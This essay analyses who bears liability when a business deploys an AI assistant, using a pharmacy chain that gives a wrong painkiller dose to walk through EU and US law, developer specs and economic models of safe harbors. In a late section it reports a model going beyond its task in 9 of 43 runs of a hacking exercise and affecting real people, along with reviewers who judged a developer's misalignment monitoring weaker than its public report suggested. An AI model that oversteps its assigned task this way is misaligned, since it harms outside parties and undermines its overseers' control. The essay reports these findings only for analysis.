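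In *Dutrueux* (2011), the European Court of Justice rejected that argument. A hospital that buys equipment and uses it on patients is not part of the chain of production and marketing, so the directive did not regulate its liability. France could hold the hospital liable without fault, as long as the patient and the hospital could still pursue the manufacturer. The new directive also preserves national claims on other grounds, so the same reasoning should apply.

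Being outside the directive therefore spares a deployer one kind of claim and leaves it open to whatever national law provides. How the pharmacy chain obtained its assistant would determine whether it was outside:

| How the chain obtained the assistant | Its likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Bought a finished assistant that carries the vendor's name | A user, or possibly a distributor |
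| Bought a finished assistant and presented it as its own | Manufacturer |
| Bought a finished assistant and substantially modified it | Manufacturer, unless the developer authorized or consented to the change |
| Built it on a general-purpose model | Probably manufacturer of the assistant, with the model as a component |

The chain might count as a distributor because the customer used the product herself. The European Court noted that the hospital, by contrast, had not supplied Dutrueux, the patient on the heated mattress, with a product for his own use. But a distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

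The developer's documents matter most when the chain modifies a finished assistant. If the guide told health businesses to connect their drug leaflets to the assistant, the developer arguably authorized the change and remains the manufacturer. If the chain connected the assistant to patients' medical records without the developer's consent, and this created new dangers, the chain could become liable as the manufacturer of the modified product. Authorization matters more than careful compliance with the rest of the guide, as it does under the AI LEAD Act in the United States.

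### Which instructions excuse a manufacturer

In the original example, the chain built its assistant on a licensed model, so it is probably the manufacturer and could be liable to the customer even if it was not at fault. Article 11 of the directive lists the defenses, which the defendant has to prove. It can show, for example, that it never put the product on the market, or that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Countries may withhold that second defense in some circumstances. The defendant can also show that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale, though usually not if the defect is in software that the manufacturer still controls.

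Another defense covers a defect that is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. It probably would not protect the chain, which might argue that the AI Act obliged it to follow the developer's instructions and so made them legal requirements. The defense concerns what the law required of the product, and the recitals limit it to cases where complying was precisely the reason for the defect. The AI Act also requires a deployer to stop using the system when following the instructions may be dangerous.

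Only one defense in Article 11 excuses a company for following another company's instructions, and it protects component makers. A component maker is not liable if the defect in the finished product is attributable to the product's design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. For instance, a software firm might supply a dose calculator to a company that sells a pharmacy assistant. The company tells the firm to report the limit for each medicine separately and never to add up medicines that contain the same drug. The firm does so, and a customer takes too much. If the firm proves that the defect is attributable to the company's instructions, it is not liable. The company is still liable, because the directive holds it responsible for the whole product, including its components.

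Like the American rule for builders, this defense excuses a supplier that followed its customer's instructions. The pharmacy chain followed its supplier's instructions, and Article 11 gives a manufacturer no defense for doing that.

The component defense could even help the developer against the customer. If the chain had told the assistant to answer in one line and leave out caveats, the developer could argue that the defect came from the chain's design, not from the model it supplied as a component. The chain's best response would be that it had configured the model exactly as the guide recommended.

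If the chain has to compensate the customer for a fault in the model, it can try to recover the money from the developer under national law. It can't do so if the developer was a small company when it put the model on the market and the chain had waived the claim by contract. The directive allows these waivers in order to protect small software firms, but they don't affect the customer's own claim.

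A European country could not use the proposed safe harbor to shield the chain from this kind of liability. The directive forbids national laws and contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person, and it does not let countries add their own defenses. A country would have more freedom to protect a business that only uses an AI system, because the directive leaves that business's liability to national law. The safe harbor could therefore cover a pharmacy that bought a finished assistant, but it would do little for one that built its own.

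### The proposal the Commission withdrew

The EU tried to write special rules for fault claims involving AI. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) proposed making such claims easier to prove. Its explanatory memorandum cited a 2020 survey in which liability ranked among the three biggest barriers to AI use by European companies. American supporters of safe harbors make a similar complaint about liability, but the Commission responded by trying to help claimants.

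According to a European Parliament summary, the claimant still had to prove the defendant's fault. The law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *New presumption of causal link relating to AI systems* that, in a claim against the user of a high-risk system, she could do this by showing that the user had not followed the instructions for use or had not suspended the system when it should have. If this fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and the output had led to her injury, the court would presume that the fault caused the output. The defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by proving a different cause.

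The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) used the example of a company that delivers packages by drone and does not follow the instructions for use. Suppose the instructions forbid flights in strong wind, the company flies anyway, and the drone hits a pedestrian. Under the proposal, the pedestrian would not have had to prove that the wind, rather than an unrelated flaw in the software, led the drone to choose the wrong path, which would be very hard to do.

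The proposal had no matching presumption for a company that followed the instructions. If the drone operator had stayed within the wind limit, the pedestrian could not have used a breach of that limit to prove fault, but she could have tried to prove that the operator was careless in some other way. Under the draft text published by EU Monitor, if a defendant ignored a court's order to disclose evidence, the court would also have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

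The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) aligned the draft with the final AI Act. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A claimant who relies on a deployer's breach of the instructions must now prove causation under national rules.

European law, like American law on safety statutes, still gives more weight to a breach than to compliance. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer who ignores the instructions will breach a statutory duty, but following them won't settle whether the deployer should have done more.

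### The painkiller case in France

If the pharmacy chain were a private business in France, the customer could bring a fault claim under Article 1240 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone whose fault harms someone else to repair the damage. As in an American negligence case, the chain could offer evidence that it followed the guide to show that it took care, and she could answer that a careful pharmacy would have had a pharmacist check the answers.

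Her case would look stronger if the chain had ignored the guide and never offered customers a human pharmacist. But she would have to prove that this omission contributed to her injury, and the chain could reply that she trusted the assistant and would not have asked anyone else. The withdrawn directive might have helped her if the assistant had been a high-risk system. If the chain built the assistant, she could avoid the problem by bringing a product liability claim, which would not require her to prove that the chain was careless. She would still have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused her injury, though the product liability directive's presumptions would help where they apply.

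If a public hospital had used the assistant to set a patient's dose during treatment, the rule in *Dutrueux* would probably require the hospital to compensate the patient for the product's failure, even if it had followed every instruction. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This is almost the reverse of the AI LEAD Act's dismissal rule.

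## Are today's specifications and system cards fit for deployers to rely on?

The pharmacy chain in the painkiller example had an unusually convenient guide, which listed four things to do. But the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their general-purpose models are mostly about the models, and the passages for deployers largely leave it to them to check the models' answers.

### What the documents ask a deployer to do

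In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", in which the model may understand the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. The remedies it lists, such as avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty, are all steps for the model to take. A pharmacy using the model would learn about the danger from this passage but not how to guard against it. The passage could even hurt the pharmacy in court, because the pharmacy could no longer argue that nobody had warned it.

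The same version includes a principle that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. OpenAI commits to this for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the principle too, but doesn't require it, because it "may not make sense in all cases". OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest text with the previous one and found this group of principles unchanged.

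A deployer can't read everything that shapes the model's answers either. The public Spec may leave out details, and OpenAI may add messages to a conversation without the business knowing. If one of those messages contributed to a wrong dose, the pharmacy could not have spotted the problem, however carefully it had read the documents.

Anthropic also wrote its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mainly for the model. Its most important point for deployers is that businesses that accept Anthropic's usage policy take on responsibility for the appropriate use of Claude on their platforms.

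System cards are closer to test reports than to manuals. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. It includes a warning that the model does not replace a medical professional and is not intended to diagnose or treat disease. A pharmacy could learn from the scores that GPT-5 handled health questions better than earlier models, but not how often it would get a painkiller dose wrong. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is much shorter and covers the model's limits in a few general phrases about hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and weak logical and causal reasoning.

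The clearest directions are in the usage policies and service terms. These were the three companies' rules on medical advice in late 2025:

| Document | Rule on medical advice | Did the pharmacy chain comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | A qualified professional must review medical guidance before it reaches a consumer, and the business must disclose its use of AI | No, because no pharmacist read the answer |
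| OpenAI's usage policies | No tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | Unclear, because customers could ask for a pharmacist but none had to read the answers |
| Google's terms for the Gemini API | No use for medical advice | Probably not |

The chain followed its deployment guide exactly, but it would still have broken Anthropic's rule and probably Google's. If one developer published both a lenient guide and a strict policy, the chain could not tell which one it had to follow to qualify for a safe harbor.

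Contracts further weaken the case for reliance. Under Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025, the customer is responsible for deciding whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and where a human should review them. The customer must also tell its own users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is". A pharmacy that has signed these terms can hardly claim that it trusted what the developer said about the model's answers. Passing the notice on to customers might not protect the pharmacy either, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case saw no reason for customers to have to double-check what they read on a company's website.

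### Five values and fewer details

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: the model should stay faithful to people's intentions, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, that the company also dropped most of its style rules. Models are now supposed to adapt their style to people's preferences.

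Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and the ranking of instructions is essentially the same. The removal of guidance on tone and bullet points is unlikely to matter to a court.

It might miss other kinds of detail that earlier versions of the Spec contained, such as the advice that models show their working before answering difficult questions that needed calculation. OpenAI considers this advice less necessary now because newer models learn the habit in training. But a judge could have quickly checked a chat log against that rule. In the painkiller case, the working might also have shown the customer that the assistant had left the cold remedy out of its sum.

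The new guidance on context is much harder to check. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not use what it remembers about someone merely because it can. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misunderstood it, or that it would reach the wrong people. Suppose the customer told the pharmacy's assistant about a liver condition in the spring, and the assistant did not mention the condition when she asked about the painkiller in the autumn. Most people would probably think it should have. But the Spec only lists considerations, so a court would have to weigh them itself.

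Judges and juries apply standards that call for judgment, such as "reasonable care", every day, but a Spec that relies on judgment doesn't save them any work. Under the new Spec, acting with care includes following relevant professional norms, as Newsroom America reports. To decide whether an AI assistant had answered a question about doses with care, a court would have to find out how careful pharmacists answer such questions, which it would have to do in an ordinary negligence case anyway.

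OpenAI has set itself a standard for rules that would suit a court well. OpenAI wants a reader to be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader would recognize as clearly inside or outside the lines. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples fall short of being useful in this way, because their answers are obvious and they give little help with difficult cases. (The painkiller case isn't difficult in this sense. A confident answer with the wrong dose is at odds with any version of the Spec.)

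Some of the new examples would give a court something definite to check. In one that KIberblick describes, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks for confirmation if the payee's bank details have changed. Even here, though, the model has to do the asking. The deployer complies only by leaving the behavior switched on, and what the deployer may switch off can change between versions. Mowshowitz reports, for example, that in October OpenAI moved its main rule on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override explicitly.

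Anthropic's constitution is even less like a checklist. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions cover matters such as helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic mostly relies on Claude's judgment for everything else, including medicines.

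A court would also struggle to decide whether a developer had written an adequate specification. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026), Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note that little independent guidance exists for writing one. They propose some and list eight open problems.

### How much the documents leave out

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' disclosures since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 2025 edition rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, risks and how people use a model after its release. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies, so the lower average doesn't mean that every company disclosed less. The index also measures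 only whether a company disclosed information, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a pharmacist could act on it.

Many deployers buy an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, rather than access to a bare model. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., February 2026) collected public information on 30 agents and invited the developers to correct it. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Most of the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer could therefore find a long system card for the model but almost nothing about the safety of the product it had bought.

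Documentation for openly shared models has been thinner for years. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Most models on the site had no card. About three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about one in six had a section on limitations, and a similar share had one on evaluation. Hobbyists and students upload many of these models, so the figures are weak evidence of what a large company would supply. They are more relevant to a small business that downloads a free model and hopes to qualify for a safe harbor by following its card.

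### Whether models do what the documents describe

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the method behind OpenAI's compliance figures of 72 to 89 percent. Guo and Wolfe used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, a business has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model complies if it writes only one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer counted as compliant if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 87 percent, failed about 77 of the 596 tests.

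That averages fewer than three tests per clause, which is too few for a deployer that depends on one rule. A model that breaks a rule one time in five would still pass three tests in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, partly because a minor rule counts as much as a vital one. They also left out images, agents and users who try to trick the model.

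In theory, Guo and Wolfe's grader needed only the Spec to judge an answer, but they found that it graded more accurately with a short note on what compliance meant in that particular conversation. A judge or juror would presumably need similar help. The developer's staff would be the obvious people to give it, but in a lawsuit over the developer's own product, the customer's lawyer would have good reason to object.

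Outside researchers have also found gaps between models' behavior and their developers' published guidelines. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from those guidelines. They used the developers' own models as judges, reasoning that a developer's model should at least satisfy a judge from the same developer. Compliance still fell short by up to 20 percent.

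A specification can also contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues, researchers connected with Anthropic and the startup Thinking Machines, tested for this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, such as business success and fairness, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' answers differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

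Researchers checked OpenAI's models against OpenAI's Spec. On the requests on which models had disagreed most, all OpenAI models broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often as on the others. Some failures came from the Spec's own text. For example, the principle of assuming that users have good intentions can conflict with the safety rules when a request might be dangerous. Three AI judges that read the same Spec agreed only moderately about which answers complied, often because they interpreted its wording differently.

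This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a court to use the Spec as a test. If careful readers can't agree on whether an answer complied, neither the deployer nor the injured person can predict how a court would rule. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard requests, so everyday questions should cause less disagreement. Both outside studies also predate the October 2026 revision, which may have removed some of the contradictions.

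The conditions of a test also matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The model had internet access and lacked the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases, so an ordinary business couldn't use 9 in 43 as an estimate of its own risk.

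### What reviewers learned from the unpublished evidence

A deployer sees only what the developer chooses to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic released a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks from its models. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

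Reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

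Anyone who read only the public version could not have known about those examples. The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal report alone and Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. According to METR, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

METR had fuller access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up research and development. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's review of the previous report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section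 in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was more critical. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 edition that this risk was very low.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a problem either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it affected their assessment of chemical and biological risks. A deployer that relied on a description of the filter during those months could have been wrong even though the developer had written it in good faith.

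These reports probably get more outside scrutiny than almost any other document an AI company writes about its models. They are about catastrophes, and a pharmacy has no reason to read 186 pages on them before putting an assistant on its website. But if withheld examples can change expert reviewers' view of a report like this, the pharmacy should be cautious about a deployment guide that nobody outside the company has checked. Virginia Mason had the same problem with Olympus, whose emails about the missing brush came out only through litigation.

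### Which documents could support reliance, and for which uses

Deployers can rely on usage policies mainly to learn what not to do. If a developer forbids medical advice and a pharmacy uses the model to give it anyway, a court can easily see that the pharmacy broke the rule, and few people would want a safe harbor to cover it. Obeying the prohibitions is much weaker evidence of care, because a business can avoid every forbidden use and still run a permitted one badly.

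Deployers can also rely, within limits, on what developers publish about configuration. For example, KIberblick explains that under OpenAI's Spec, a business's explicit instructions outrank any preferences the model infers about a user from earlier conversations. A furniture shop that tells its assistant never to promise a discount can reasonably expect it to obey most of the time. If the assistant promises one anyway, the shop has a fair argument that it set the system up properly. The loss would also be small, so it matters less if the liability protection is too generous.

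A deployer that reads about a known weakness in a system card should plan for it. But developers often leave out test results and limitations, so a card without a warning about doses is no evidence that the model gets doses right. A model specification can help a deployer recognize that an odd answer is a fault to report rather than something the developer intended, which is one of the reasons OpenAI gives for publishing its Spec.

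None of these documents is good enough to justify letting an assistant give painkiller doses without supervision. A pharmacy would need instructions written for that use, with error rates from tests on real questions about medicines, and someone other than the developer would need to have checked them. The labeling of an FDA-reviewed medical device comes closest, though the Olympus case shows that even this can fail. For now, the most useful instruction in the three companies' documents is Anthropic's requirement that a qualified professional review medical guidance before a consumer sees it. A pharmacy that followed it would seldom need a safe harbor, because the pharmacist would usually catch a wrong dose.

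## Would a shielded deployer take less care?

A shielded deployer would probably take less care, at least where it knows of a useful precaution that the developer left out of its guide. A business that has to pay for accidents has a financial reason to take that precaution, but it has much less reason if following the guide already gives it full protection. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because the few studies of real compliance defenses found only small changes in behavior.

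### Accidents that two companies can prevent

Economists who study accident law look for the "least cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Herbosch argues that for AI this party is generally the developer, who chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that might reproduce sensitive training data. Limiting this in the model is more reliable than asking every company that builds on the model to add its own safeguard.

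Many accidents can be prevented cheaply in more than one way, though. In the pharmacy case, the developer could train the model to add up medicines that contain the same drug, and the chain could have a pharmacist check the answers. Each step would catch some errors that the other missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the work of Steven Shavell, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, for the general rule that when several parties can each reduce the harm, a party that bears none of the loss is likely to spend too little on preventing it. A full safe harbor would put a compliant deployer in that position.

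### The pharmacy's yearly bill

Suppose that wrong answers from the chain's assistant would cause $1,000,000 of harm a year if nobody took precautions. Suppose also that the developer's guide is better than in the original example, and tells the chain to have a pharmacist review risky answers about doses. The review costs $150,000 a year and cuts the annual harm to $400,000.

The chain can also add its own check by having staff test the assistant each week on the cold remedies the chain sells, some of which contain the painkiller under a store-brand name that the model handles badly. This costs $50,000 and cuts the remaining harm to $200,000. The guide doesn't include this check because the developer doesn't know which products the chain sells.

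| The chain's position | What it buys | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no precautions | Nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Liable, and knows of the local check | Both precautions | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Shielded if it follows the guide | Documented review only | $150,000 | $400,000 | $550,000 |
| Liable, but could not have known of the check | Documented review only | $150,000 | $400,000 | $550,000 |

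A liable chain that knows of the check will buy it, because the check costs $50,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm that the chain would otherwise have to pay for. This holds under negligence as well as strict liability, since skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent is negligent under the Learned Hand test. A shielded chain saves $50,000 by skipping the check, but its customers suffer another $200,000 of harm, so society is $150,000 worse off.

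In the last row of the table, the chain could not have known of the check, so making it liable does nothing to prevent the harm and only changes who pays for it. The case against the shield therefore depends on whether deployers have useful information that the developer lacks.

However, a deployer partly chooses what it knows. Suppose the chain could spend $20,000 searching old complaints, with an even chance of discovering the problem with the store brand. A successful search would save a liable chain $150,000 after paying for the check, so the search is worth $75,000 on average. That exceeds the $20,000 cost, so a liable chain would search. A shielded chain has no financial reason to do so. A court that considered only what the chain had known would miss the loss from not searching.

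The figures also depend on liability working well, which it may not. The check pays for itself only if the chain expects to bear at least $50,000 of the $200,000. If just one in ten injured customers sues, perhaps because the others never connect their illness with the assistant, even a liable chain would expect to save only $20,000 and would skip the check. A shielded chain might buy the check anyway if it expected bad publicity to cost it more than $50,000 in lost sales. The shield matters most when injured people would sue and the public would not otherwise find out.

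### One standard for very different deployers

Shavell worked out the general version of this problem long before anyone deployed a chatbot. In his model, a business spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The best amount of care is the one that minimizes the total of the two costs:

x + p(x) × h

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of getting businesses to spend that amount. One is for a regulator to set a standard. In the model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each business might do, so it sets a single standard suited to the average. Businesses that pose less risk than average then spend too much, and riskier businesses spend too little.

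Liability lets each business use what it knows about its own risk, but it has a weakness too. A business ignores harm that it doesn't expect to pay for, so it minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where *q* is the chance that the victim sues and *y* is what the business owns. If it is unlikely to face a lawsuit, or too poor to pay, it takes too little care.

Shavell's solution is usually to combine a mandatory standard with liability. Every business must meet the standard but remains liable, so those that pose the most risk take more care than it requires. The standard alone is enough only if liability is so weak that it would not lead any business to take more care. If victims always sue and businesses can always pay, liability alone is best.

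Under a safe harbor, a business that meets the standard is no longer liable, so the riskiest deployers lose their reason to exceed it. The standard is also voluntary, and a furniture shop whose assistant can do little damage may find it cheaper to ignore it and pay the occasional claim. The pharmacy chain has much more to lose in court, so it would gladly meet the standard but do no more. The shield would therefore appeal most to high-risk deployers, who should take more care than a uniform standard requires.

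Shavell's model also implies that a guide has to be stricter if following it is to replace liability. The best standard is generally lower when liability operates alongside it than when it works alone, because liability makes up for some of what the standard leaves out. The furniture shop would therefore have to meet a stricter standard to be protected.

In an extension of the model that fits AI closely, Shavell splits the harm into a part that depends on each business's circumstances, which only the business knows, and a part common to all businesses, which only the regulator knows. A business that underestimates the common part takes too little care even if it is fully liable. With the developer in the regulator's place, the common part would be the AI model's tendency to get totals wrong, and the chain's own part would depend on its customers and stock. The developer can then improve the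 chain's care just by using the guide to inform it about the AI model. This is a reason to publish a guide, but it doesn't require releasing the chain from liability for the part of the harm that only the chain knows.

### What only the deployer knows

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division in practice. Users, including professional users such as firms, best understand how they will use an AI system. But they may not know about failures that someone further back in the supply chain has identified, and nobody in the chain has complete information.

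For the pharmacy chain, the missing part of the developer's picture would include:

- its users, such as how many are elderly, take several medicines or read English with difficulty;
- its local data, including leaflets that are out of date and store brands that appear in no public database;
- its staffing, since an offer to speak to a pharmacist is worth little on a Saturday night if none is on duty;
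- complaints, which customers are likely to take to the shop rather than to a model developer they may never have heard of;
- the decision to stop, because the chain can block questions about doses that afternoon, while the developer may need weeks to correct the model.

A developer could ask deployers about some of these things, but it could hardly write a guide that anticipated the answers for every pharmacy, bank and furniture shop. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) similarly argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a model's original developer is unlikely to predict every modification other companies make, or to know each sector well enough to adapt the model itself.

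The decision to stop is especially hard to put into a guide, because a guide explains how to run a system and seldom whether a particular business should run it at all. Strict liability can affect that decision. *Liability Rules in Principle* explains that businesses facing the full cost of almost any harm have a reason to change how much they do something as well as how they do it. Without an exception modeled on the AI Act's duty to stop, an American shield would let the chain keep the assistant running through a week of complaints.

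### When the developer reacts too

The deployer's care also depends on the developer's, and economists have begun to model the two together. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety and negotiates fees with the businesses, which then decide how much safety training to add themselves. The businesses' own data may be more relevant to their tasks, so the paper treats that data as more effective than the supplier's. One example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations.

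In the main version of the model, only the businesses bear the consequences of accidents, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit of a safer AI model.

Tsoy does not study a safe harbor, but the model suggests that one would normally make extra safety training worth less to businesses, because it would reduce their accident costs. They would also pay less for a safer AI model, which could weaken the supplier's incentive to improve safety unless the supplier became liable in their place. The businesses would still have their reputations to protect. Tsoy's model deals with everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and it measures economic welfare in the market, so it doesn't settle how much protection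 injured people need.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) describe a different problem in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a weak safety requirement that applies only to the deployer can make the final product less safe. As a simple case, suppose the developer and deployer each earn $1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and each pays, in dollars, the square of the number of units it adds. With no rule, each adds half a unit, so the product has one unit of safety. The developer's profit is $1 minus 25 cents, or 75 cents.

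Now suppose the law requires the deployer to bring the product up to 0.8 units of safety. If the developer adds nothing, the deployer must add all 0.8. The developer earns 80 cents without spending anything, which is more than before, and the deployer still makes a 16-cent profit, so it stays in business. But safety has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements on both companies avoid this result and can raise safety above the unregulated level.

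A deployer that badly wants protection would treat a safe harbor as a legal requirement, even though it isn't one, and the developer could then leave more of the work to its customers. This effect on the developer is less certain than the simple effect on the deployer. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and says the results differ because the earlier paper simplifies costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining.

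### What a clear standard could improve

The best argument for a shield is that courts make mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) model businesses that need extra precautions and businesses that don't, with courts that sometimes confuse the two. A safe business may then have to pay damages for skipping a precaution that would have achieved nothing. A business that expects this may give up the activity, even one that does other people a lot of good.

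Suppose that each year an assistant earns a two-branch pharmacy $15,000 and saves its customers $100,000 in time and trouble, but also causes $20,000 of harm that no sensible precaution would prevent. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, the pharmacy would owe nothing for that harm and would keep the assistant. If it expects courts to hold it liable anyway, it will switch the assistant off to avoid a loss of $5,000, and society will lose a net benefit of $95,000.

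Small businesses also have trouble knowing how much care is enough. A $50,000 safety check that makes sense for a national chain would be wasteful for a pharmacy whose customers might suffer $10,000 of harm without it. The Learned Hand test accounts for this, but the pharmacy's owner can't be sure that a jury will, and may buy the check out of fear. Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately, and an open-ended duty to test could too.

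These problems don't always justify full protection. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, a regulator examines each business beforehand and decides whether it needs precautions. The businesses it clears should escape liability entirely if the regulator never clears an unsafe one, or if the activity is so valuable that society wants even unsafe businesses to carry it on without precautions. Otherwise, it is better to reduce the damages a cleared business might owe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit vaccines but not airplanes.

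A developer's guide would protect a careful pharmacy and a careless one on the same terms if both followed it, because nobody would examine the individual deployer. The second route to full protection might still cover a furniture shop's assistant, which is useful and can do little damage, but it is much harder to argue that society benefits from unsupervised advice on painkiller doses.

A clear standard could also lead deployers who now take no precautions to take some. In the pharmacy figures, a chain that takes no precautions costs society $1,000,000 a year, one that takes both costs $400,000, and one that follows only the guide costs $550,000. If a quarter of chains now take no precautions and the rest take both, the average is also $550,000. So if more than a quarter take none, and a shield led every chain to follow only the guide, total costs would fall even though the chains that now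 take both precautions would become less careful.

But the shield might not persuade them. A chain that takes no precautions because it never expects a lawsuit has little use for protection from one. A chain that doesn't know what to do would benefit from a good guide with or without a shield. The shield would make the most difference to a chain that knows what to do but thinks a court would find it liable anyway.

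### What doctors and pilots did

American states have tried compliance defenses for doctors. *Medical Malpractice*, a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found the evidence too limited to show whether these defenses work (Mello and Kachalia, 2016).

In the 1990s, Maine ran the most closely studied experiment. Doctors in four specialties could opt in and use compliance with selected guidelines as an affirmative defense. A committee made up mostly of doctors chose 22 guidelines, based on those of national medical associations. Between 58 and 90 percent of eligible doctors joined, depending on the specialty. After five years, insurers had reported only one claim in which a doctor used the defense.

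Evaluators compared obstetric care in Maine during the program with care there in the previous five years and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Doctors in the program improved more than the others at following the guidelines on fetal distress and documented their compliance more often. Cesarean rates fell, but they fell at least as much in the comparison groups. Only one in five doctors said the program had changed how they practiced, and many said they already followed the guidelines. Nobody evaluated whether mothers or babies did better.

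The cesarean result matters because safe harbors for doctors are partly meant to reduce defensive medicine, the tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to avoid lawsuits. It is mildly reassuring that cesareans didn't fall faster in Maine, as they might have if protection quickly led doctors to drop whatever the guidelines didn't require. But only 38 percent of doctors thought the program had reduced their malpractice risk, so it was a weak test of how people behave when they feel safe from lawsuits.

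Other states provide even less evidence. Florida offered a similar defense for cesareans from 1994, but only 20 percent of obstetricians took part, and by January 1998 there was no known case of anyone using it. Minnesota went further and made approved guidelines an absolute defense, but Mello and Kachalia found no formal evaluation, and the state did not renew the program. (Ohio's defense for data security has no published evaluation of its effect on care either.)

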